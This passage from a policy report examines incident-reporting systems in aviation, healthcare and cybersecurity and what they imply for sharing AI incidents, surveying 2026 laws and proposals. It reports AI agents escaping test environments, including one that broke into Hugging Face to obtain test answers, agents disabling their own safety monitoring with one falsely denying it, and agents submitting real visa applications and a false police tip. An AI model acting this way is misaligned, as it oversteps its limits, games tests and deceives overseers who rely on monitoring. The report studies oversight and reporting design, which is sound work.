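Complaints are also a form of reporting, so these figures may not match the change in actual theft. If a new law leads more victims to discover that their data was stolen, complaints could rise while theft falls, and the law would look less effective than it was. Kesari's results also concern duties to tell an authority, so they don't show that companies learned from each other's breaches.

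The evidence for learning systems in healthcare is weaker. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined the effects of reporting and showed that some hospitals had changed a procedure or a ward because of reports, but there was little evidence that patients then did better or that managers had dealt with the underlying causes.

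Reporting may have helped in ways the studies could not detect. For example, a hospital that encourages staff to report errors will appear to get worse if it judges its success by the number of errors reported. But hospitals have used these systems for decades without clear benefits, which is a reason to doubt that collecting reports is enough to improve safety.

The evidence from wildlife strikes is more encouraging. Airports can fence out deer and make their land less attractive to geese, but they have little influence over birds far from the runway. Dolbeer and colleagues found that damaging strikes on commercial aircraft below 1,500 feet fell from 398 a year to 259 between 2000 and 2015, even though populations of many large birds grew. Damaging strikes above that height did not decline. A general change, such as tougher aircraft, should have reduced strikes at all heights, so the airports'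 work was probably responsible for much of the difference. Strike reports helped airports decide which species to target, but would not have reduced strikes without fences and other measures.

The larger fall in accidents at railroads that joined C3RS is weaker evidence, because those railroads had chosen to join.

### Why aviation's record proves less than it seems to

Advocates of incident reporting often point to aviation, where fatal accidents have become far rarer over several decades. Reporting probably contributed, but much of the fall came before ASRS opened in 1976, as airlines replaced piston engines with more reliable jets. Later improvements included better simulators, crew training and collision alarms. After the 1974 crash near Dulles, which also led to ASRS, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground. If fewer airliners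 then flew into mountains, both the alarms and the reporting system could have contributed.

There is also no obvious comparison group. Pilots at every US airline could report to ASRS from the day it opened, so nobody can compare airlines that had access with similar ones that did not. Comparing countries is little better, because those with good reporting systems often also have newer aircraft and stronger regulators.

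Fatal accidents are now so rare that even a large improvement can be hard to detect. Suppose a new mechanism halves the expected number from two a year to one. If accidents happen independently, a year with the mechanism still has a 26% chance of two or more accidents, while a year without it has a 41% chance of one or none. It could take a decade or more of data to distinguish the two rates.

Reporting improves safety partly by prompting other improvements. A pilot's report may lead an engineer to redesign an alarm, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between the report and the alarm. It is easier to measure the effect of one change at a time. For example, if reports lead an airport to repaint its markings, the airport could count how many pilots nearly turn onto a closed stretch of pavement before and after the repainting.

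### What to measure from the first day

The designers of a new mechanism can plan its evaluation before it opens, which is no longer possible for ASRS. They should start measuring harm among future members at least a year before the opening, since nobody can reliably reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Count flights, patients or hours of use | Whether incidents are growing faster than activity |
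| Serious harm per unit of exposure | Use insurance claims, hospital records or other sources outside the mechanism | Whether people are safer |
| Share of incidents reported | Check a random sample of members' records each year | Whether more reports mean more danger or more trust |
| Overlap between sources | Count duplicate reports before merging them | Roughly how many incidents nobody reported |
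| Severity of reported incidents | Ask on the form | Whether people have begun to report smaller problems |
| Delays | Record the dates of the incident, report, warning and fix | Which step in the reporting loop is slow |
| Recurrence | Check whether members have the same incident after a warning | Whether the warning worked |

Counts of members and messages help operators run a sharing mechanism but show little about its effect on safety. For example, the volume of Automated Indicator Sharing collapsed in 2022, but that drop did not show whether any participant suffered more attacks.

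Checking a sample of records need not be expensive. If auditors found 200 incidents in a random sample and members had reported 70 of them, the reporting rate would be 35%, give or take about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a mechanism that receives reports of roughly a third of incidents from one that receives reports of roughly half. The auditors should not use the mechanism's own reports to choose which records to check, because the sample would then include too many incidents that members had already reported.

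The mechanism could also create the comparison group that aviation lacks. If 40 organisations apply and it has enough staff to serve only 20 in the first year, it could choose the first 20 at random. Comparing serious harm in the two groups would then give better evidence of its effect than comparing volunteers with organisations that refused to join. With so few organisations, only a large effect would be visible in a year, so the mechanism should also compare how quickly each group fixes known problems. Withholding urgent warnings from the other 20 would be hard to justify, so the mechanism could send those to everyone and stagger only the detailed analysis and advice.

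## How AI incidents are shared now

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself using other software, escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this in a blog post, as Cameron reported on 22 July (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). By 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). On 26 August it published an official report on the failures behind the breach (Washenko, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

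OpenAI took longer to disclose other incidents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

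Anthropic made its own disclosures in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted visa applications there. The department processed none of them. Another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both incidents.

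| What the agent did | When | When the organisation affected learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted one visa application | May | 8 October | More than four months |
| Submitted 19 more | August | 8 October | Five to ten weeks |
| Sent police a false tip | July | Early October | Roughly two months |
| Breached the Medicare portal | June | September | Two to four months |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. It detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the time that detection and reporting had taken. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, while better monitoring might have shortened it much more.

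According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic's public report left out the names of the affected systems, but a State Department official supplied the details of the visa applications. Even when a developer removes names from its own report, the other organisation involved can still disclose details of the incident.

### The channels in December 2026

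AI developers and governments have proposed several ways to share incidents but have set up only some of them, and few are alike.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What it covers | Deadline | Protection | What comes back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | None; sharing is continuous | An agreement among members | Other members' information | Operating |
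| AI Incident Database | The public | Harm and near harm | None | None | Public records | Operating |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exemption from public-records law | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Law, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | No immunity | Yearly reports | Law, from January 2027 |
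| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Confidentiality for business secrets | Nothing specified | Law, in force |
| US task force's demand | The federal government | Security incidents involving AI models | Immediate | Agencies urged to go easy on companies | Nothing specified | A demand without stated penalties |
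| US key practices | Affected parties, three federal agencies and the public | Agents that overstep their limits, and near misses | Depends on the incident | No immunity | Nothing guaranteed | Voluntary guidance |
| AI-ISAC | Operators of critical infrastructure | Threats related to AI | – | – | Warnings | Planned |
| SAFE | A neutral exchange | Agent incidents and some near misses | Four business days | Confidentiality, no safe harbour | Analysis and recommended controls | Proposed |
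| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed | Serious incidents | None | – | Shared alerts | A pledge |

### Exchange among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing that frontier AI developers have to an ISAC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information with each other. Slides from a workshop run by the US standards agency, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what the exchange covers:

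- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- **Threats**, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal a model or tamper with it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as advanced hacking or help with making biological weapons.

If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models, it can warn them with little harm to its reputation, because they all have the same weakness. Admitting that its own agent had broken into somebody's server would be more embarrassing, and such an incident doesn't fit neatly into the Forum's three categories. The developer could tell the others that its model had become better at hacking without mentioning the break-in.

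The Forum also has so few members that a report describing how a particular model behaved would probably reveal who had sent it.

Competition law may also limit what members exchange. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to compare signs of distillation attacks, but that uncertainty about antitrust rules restricted what they shared. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects exchanges about cyber threats, but some of this information may not qualify.

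The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The workshop slides also warn against designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a duty to report. For example, an engineer might tell counterparts at other companies about odd behaviour that nobody has investigated. If a regulator could later treat that message as proof that the company knew of an incident, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message.

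In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of setting up a separate centre for critical infrastructure, the AI-ISAC, to share information about AI-related security threats. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, would rather leave this work to the existing centres.

IT-ISAC has a good case against a new centre where AI is the attacker's tool. If criminals use a language model to write more convincing fake invoices, a bank needs the warning from FS-ISAC, whose alerts its security staff already read. Another centre would give them another set of alerts to check. The case is weaker for incidents like those of 2026, because ISACs developed to deal with attackers, and nobody had told the agents to submit visa applications or send the police a false tip. To prevent similar incidents, a developer needs to know how the agent's instructions,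 tools and permissions combined to make them possible, and most of that is of little use to a bank's security officer. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members.

### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance, a group of technology companies, had more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, helped write the draft with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

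Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so

Developers would also report some near misses. The draft's reporting thresholds depend on what the system did, so they would cover an intrusion that hurt nobody. A developer could not avoid reporting by saying that its agent was supposed to be in a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

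Suppose an agent under test at a member company gets into a hotel chain's booking system. The company would tell the hotel chain as soon as it could, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days if appropriate, and explain within 90 days what it had fixed. It would have to keep the agent's instructions, its record of actions and the credentials it used. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would compare the incident with others, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend changes.

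The deadlines look achievable. US securities rules already give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material, and OpenAI's official report came about five weeks after its first announcement about Hugging Face. But the 30-day account is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a cautious lawyer would have several reasons to delay it.

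SAFE's designers modelled it on ASRS, but the two have less in common than the designers suggest. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but ASRS offers no protection to people who report accidents. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an AI agent is like a flight recorder. Flight recorders are used mainly in accident investigations, where the NTSB can demand evidence, whereas ASRS relies on voluntary reports. SAFE would combine the two approaches by asking companies to volunteer the kind of evidence that investigators usually have to obtain by law.

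SAFE would also offer companies less in return than pilots get. It has no safe harbour, since a private group can't stop a regulator from issuing a fine or a customer from suing. A preserved record of everything an agent did could be very useful to either. The alliance hopes that companies will take part anyway because security teams are used to sharing information about threats. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because Nvidia helped write the draft and the companies with the most to report had not agreed to anything. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the proposal.

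SAFE has moved slowly since August. In early September, Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described it as a proposed framework, and that month Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on the draft. If SAFE opens without the leading developers, it could still receive reports from cloud providers and companies that use agents. But it would receive reports of a failure in a developer's own tests only if the agent reached a member's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.

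People outside these companies can report incidents to public databases. Forms such as FLARE-AI can make those reports easier to compare, but they do not determine who reads the reports or acts on them.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

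The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.
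- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 probably fall outside this list. The visa applications and the false homicide tip injured nobody, and neither did the intrusion into Hugging Face, as far as OpenAI has disclosed. Only the fourth category can apply without any harm. Two incidents that OpenAI described on 20 October come closest to it. In both, agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while following routine instructions, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI would have to report such behaviour only if it showed a materially greater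 risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgement first.

California's penalties for failing to report an incident are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller developers must also report but don't face this penalty. If the state had a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which is less than a large developer might lose if reporting the incident drove away one customer.

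The law also lets others report what a company has not disclosed. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, and the law bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and raise a serious danger with the authorities. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has received, with the details anonymised and combined. If only two developers report anything, the office may have to keep the summary vague to hide who they are. It can also send reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not require it to warn other developers.

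To avoid duplicate reports, SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened. Reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

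The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more of the following year's incidents. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's definitions. Both states now require roughly the same reports, which makes compliance simpler for developers but means that both laws miss roughly the same incidents.

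### The EU AI Act

The EU treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to tell the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" about serious incidents and what they are doing about them. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

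A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition excludes near misses but covers some incidents in which nobody is injured. An agent that copied personal records might qualify because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

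The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

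Another part of the Act would require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of its rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

The AI Office must keep business secrets confidential, but it also enforces the Act, so developers report to the body that can fine them. The Act does not require the office to share lessons from these reports with developers. It could do so voluntarily, and may be better placed than any US state because it receives reports from developers in several countries under a single definition of an incident.

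### Washington's demand and the federal guidance

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October 2026. The next day a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that every AI company had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving its models, calling this a national security obligation. The visa applications prompted the announcement, which did not mention any penalty for refusing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

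Other developers could see that Anthropic had gone to the government itself and had apparently suffered no penalty. But its report also prompted a public warning that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification", which could make the next company more careful about what it admits.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system through which developers can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The Pentagon has no general power to regulate AI developers, but it is a major customer, so a company might reasonably fear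 that it would lose a contract if it reported candidly.

The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

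| Event | How the definitions would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| An agent working on a practice form submits a real one | Control incident |
| An engineer finds that an agent under test could have reached the internet | Control near miss |
| A criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them | Not mainly a control incident, because somebody directed the agent |
| Hackers steal a model's weights | Cybersecurity incident |

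These definitions suit the events of 2026 much better than California's. They don't require an injury, or even an effect outside the company, so a developer can report a weakness in its own test environment before an agent exploits it.

The guidance recommends telling affected parties, the government and the public. It also recommends that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. That might have helped in Philadelphia, where the police had the false tip for weeks before Anthropic detected it. But the police would have needed a reason to suspect that it came from an AI system, and a tip from a model may look just like one from a person.

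Hoefer welcomes the guidance but points out that a useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. The administration seems to agree. At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the threat of action could discourage companies from sharing information. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Eastland (2026) calls this a turnaround, since the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences a month earlier.

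Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Eastland reports that the aim was to get AI companies to report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a discussion of how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also describes relief for companies that are affected by AI-driven attacks and report them voluntarily and in good faith.

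Suppose an agent breaks out of a developer's test and gets into a power company's network. If the relief covers only victims, the power company can admit that it left a password unprotected, but the developer still risks a penalty for letting the agent out. Investigators would then get a full account of the power company's lapse, but the developer would be guarded about how the agent escaped.

*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 December that the administration had issued a memo on easing companies' liability and encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats. Leniency from federal agencies, like the FAA's promise to pilots, does not stop customers from suing or states from enforcing their own laws. A company also has to consider what happens after the 12 months end, because its report will still exist.

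As of 2 November 2026, the federal government had not yet settled how to share what it learns about incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

### Incidents that cross borders

The Medicare breach involved an American company's agent and an Australian government system. California's law would not have required anybody to tell Australia, and the US task force did not yet exist. The Australian government therefore depended on its own monitoring or on OpenAI choosing to tell it.

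On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Singapore has separately proposed a cross-border pilot, which could settle practical questions that a declaration leaves open, such as which office takes calls at night and whether it may pass a foreign company's report to the hospital or power station at risk.

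### One incident and several channels

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent under test at a large Californian developer gets into a German payroll company's server and copies salary records. The developer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the agent does not deceive anyone.

| Channel | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably nothing, because nobody died or suffered an injury |
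| RAISE Act | Nothing, because it is not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Probably report to the AI Office, within five days under the code if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US task force | Disclose the incident immediately, though the penalty for silence is unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing, but it can warn other members |
| SAFE | Nothing, because the exchange has not opened |

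Under EU data-protection law, the payroll company itself normally has to tell its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, but it may not know about it until the developer tells it.

If the developer complies with all these rules, officials in Brussels and Washington will know about the agent within a week. But none of the rules requires anyone to warn another developer that may be running the same kind of test with the same gap in its network controls.

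## Which lessons carry over to AI

AI development differs in at least seven ways from the sectors that built these mechanisms. Each difference makes some of their designs less effective for AI but leaves others usable.

| How AI differs | Design it weakens | Design it leaves intact | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few rival companies develop the leading models | Removing names from reports | Exchange within a small trusted group | Reproducing a failure on a public model |
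| No licensed individual gains from a waiver | The ASRS waiver of penalties | Limits on using reports as evidence | A safe harbour for companies |
| Almost no unions | ASAP's three-party committees | Confidential reports to an outside body | Laws against retaliation |
| Few outsiders would notice an unreported event | Reliance on voluntary reports | Audits of records | Cloud providers as witnesses |
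| Some failures have no reliable fix | Keeping a flaw secret until the supplier fixes it | Warnings, and limits on what a system can reach | Sharing examples of attacks in batches |
| Reports can help attackers | A public database of detailed reports | The Traffic Light Protocol | Public lessons, with exceptions that expire |
| Many businesses use the same model | A separate body for each industry | One contact point that forwards reports | Recording the exact version of the model |

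### Who would report

Six companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026. With so few possible sources, removing a company's name from a report does little to hide who sent it. But a small group also makes leaks less likely and makes it easy to notice a company that never contributes. By the earlier formula, a report sent to five other companies has only a 0.5% chance of leaking.

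There is little public evidence of how much the six share. In a brief that month, the Frontier Model Forum said the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no examples. Six months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to release data about their models and training, which others may need in order to learn from a failure.

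*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a company to share a failure without sharing its model. If a certain string of text makes a chatbot repeat private training data, for example, the company would work out the cause, show the same failure on a public model and share that demonstration. Competitors could then test their own systems. The demonstration may also help to hide which company had the problem. But it is useless if the company has misidentified the cause, which can be hard or impossible to establish in an AI system.

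The FAA can suspend pilots' licences but promises not to if they report to ASRS, so pilots gain from reporting. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a similar promise would have to protect their employer. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and to punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without that punishment, a company could obtain protection by submitting a misleading account.

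A safe harbour that protected companies from lawsuits could also take claims away from people who were harmed, whereas under the pilots' waiver the FAA gives up only its own penalty. Limiting the safe harbour to near misses would avoid most of this problem, because few people would have grounds to sue over one.

Aviation's company programmes also rely on unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. In ASAP, a union representative can stop a manager from punishing a crew for reporting. An AI engineer who reports a badly configured test usually has no such representative. California's ban on retaliation protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover those who report a small mistake that hurt nobody.

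### Who would notice

Radar can reveal a near collision that neither pilot reports. In AI, the nearest equivalent to radar is often the victim's security staff. For example, Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. If they had reached the internet and stopped there, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed.

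Developers can also misread what they see. Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina in CircleID, describes an agent that escaped during training at Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, but the team assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They realized their own agent was responsible only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The team mentioned the escape in a much longer research paper, and Flores says the media did not pick it up for months. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses in AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries.

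Cloud providers could offer outside evidence of incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for companies that supply computing power to keep records and verify what their customers do. A provider might see unexpected traffic leaving a test environment even if the developer missed it. Monitoring raises serious privacy concerns when it covers the public's use of a model, but fewer when it covers a developer's internal tests. The greater difficulty is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are major cloud providers that also develop AI, so they would sometimes be monitoring their own activity.

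Independent researchers can find other failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to make their reports easier to send and use. But independent researchers can test only the models they have access to, and one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased.

### What happens after a report

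People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the supplier privately, allow an agreed time for a fix and then publish the flaw. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this doesn't work well for AI because the supplier may be unable to fix the flaw. Attackers often manipulate a model by altering its input, and there may be hundreds of ways to do so, so blocking one leaves the others. If the flaw is still unfixed when the agreed time ends, publishing it could give attackers a method that works.

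They propose "disclosure datasets" instead. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which developers could use to strengthen their next models. This spreads the work and gives suppliers time to prepare, but a company under attack can't wait for the next batch. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, so a slow release could also come too late.

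Many agent failures are easier to fix than flaws in a model. A developer may be unable to guarantee that a model will never try to escape a test environment, but the developer can repair the software that let it escape. Alerts like those from ASRS should therefore work better for test environments, passwords and permissions than for the model's own behaviour. The alerts would need a more restricted audience than in aviation, because a detailed account of an escape could help somebody reproduce it.

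Many kinds of business use the same AI model, which makes it harder to decide who needs a warning. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout. If the carmaker and the supermarket report to different authorities, nobody may realise that their systems share a fault. Recording the exact model version would help analysts connect the two reports.

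Wei and Heim compare this problem with pesticides, which can harm both farm workers and people who later eat the food. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, and state and federal agencies contribute to a large network of reporting systems. AI may need something similar, but it has one advantage over pesticides. When a developer corrects a model on its own servers, the fix can reach every business that uses it there, though not copies that people have already downloaded.

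### The case for an ASRS for AI

Accascina argues for copying ASRS mainly because of who would run the system and who would learn from it. SAFE's draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to an international public institution. Accascina argues that by the end of a pilot, the founding members will have decided what counts as an incident and collected the most valuable evidence, so outsiders will find it hard to change the system. The public institutions Accascina wants to involve would have no veto and no access to confidential reports.

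Accascina also argues that keeping lessons private would eventually hurt the members. Anyone with computing power and a model's weights can develop AI, and if outsiders repeat a known mistake, the resulting failures may reach the members' own systems.

The US government has so far shown less interest in sharing lessons publicly. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the White House showed selected companies a framework for overseeing the most powerful models in early August. The framework had no process for public incident reporting, and attendees could not scan or photograph it.

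Wei and Heim doubt that developers would use an ASRS for AI, but they do not reject the idea. They note that the rail reporting system failed to attract most railroads, that AI developers are rivals, and that AI can cause harm in many industries. They also warn that a close relationship between regulator and industry, like the one between the FAA and the airlines that helped aviation's voluntary programmes, could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

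Accascina makes a convincing case that a public host should own the lessons, but that alone would not give developers a reason to report. An AI version of aviation's ASRS might work better for the many businesses that use agents than for developers. A hospital employee could report that an agent had nearly sent records to the wrong patient, and removing the employee's name would protect them because the report could have come from any of thousands of hospitals. But the employee would know little about how the model was trained, so the system would still need information from developers.

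### Compulsory reports of near misses

GovAI, a research organisation, would require developers to provide this information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments:

1. require reports of near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
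4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was involved
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

GovAI's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI adds that, although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators.

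The Frontier Model Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. It argues that broad reporting requirements would bury important reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to follow the rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. But both problems have occurred in other sectors, and GovAI's plan would have to avoid them.

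To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a short notice for a wide range of events and detailed reports for a few. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, combined and without identifying details. They also object that state laws require a report when nobody is hurt only if a model both used deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company often can't establish either without an investigation, and reports are meant to let the authorities find out.

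A legal duty to report near misses also needs some way to discover hidden ones. Preserved records could do for AI what radar does for near collisions. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agent tests in a year and hides five escapes. An auditor who reads the records of 100 tests chosen at random has about a

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

chance of finding at least one. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would be up to $410,000, about four times as much as in the earlier example with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. Large developers run far more tests than this, so auditors would probably need software to search the records. The calculation also assumes that the records are complete and that the auditor would recognise an escape.

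Combining a duty to report with a safe harbour seems to have worked for Danish air traffic controllers. But the Danish law protected individuals from punishment by their own government, whereas an AI developer may face customers and regulators in dozens of countries, and a safe harbour trialled in one country would not bind the others. These differences are a good reason to start with a trial, as GovAI recommends, and see whether developers report more.

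### Conditions for success

Gekker and colleagues list six conditions that a sharing mechanism for AI should meet:

- Participants trust the institution and can predict how it will handle sensitive reports.
- Its scope is clear enough to protect proprietary information but can change as the risks do.
- Enforceable rules and strong security protect what members share.
- It produces warnings quickly enough for members to act on them.
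- It fits into members' existing security work.
- It has stable funding and ways to prevent free-riding.

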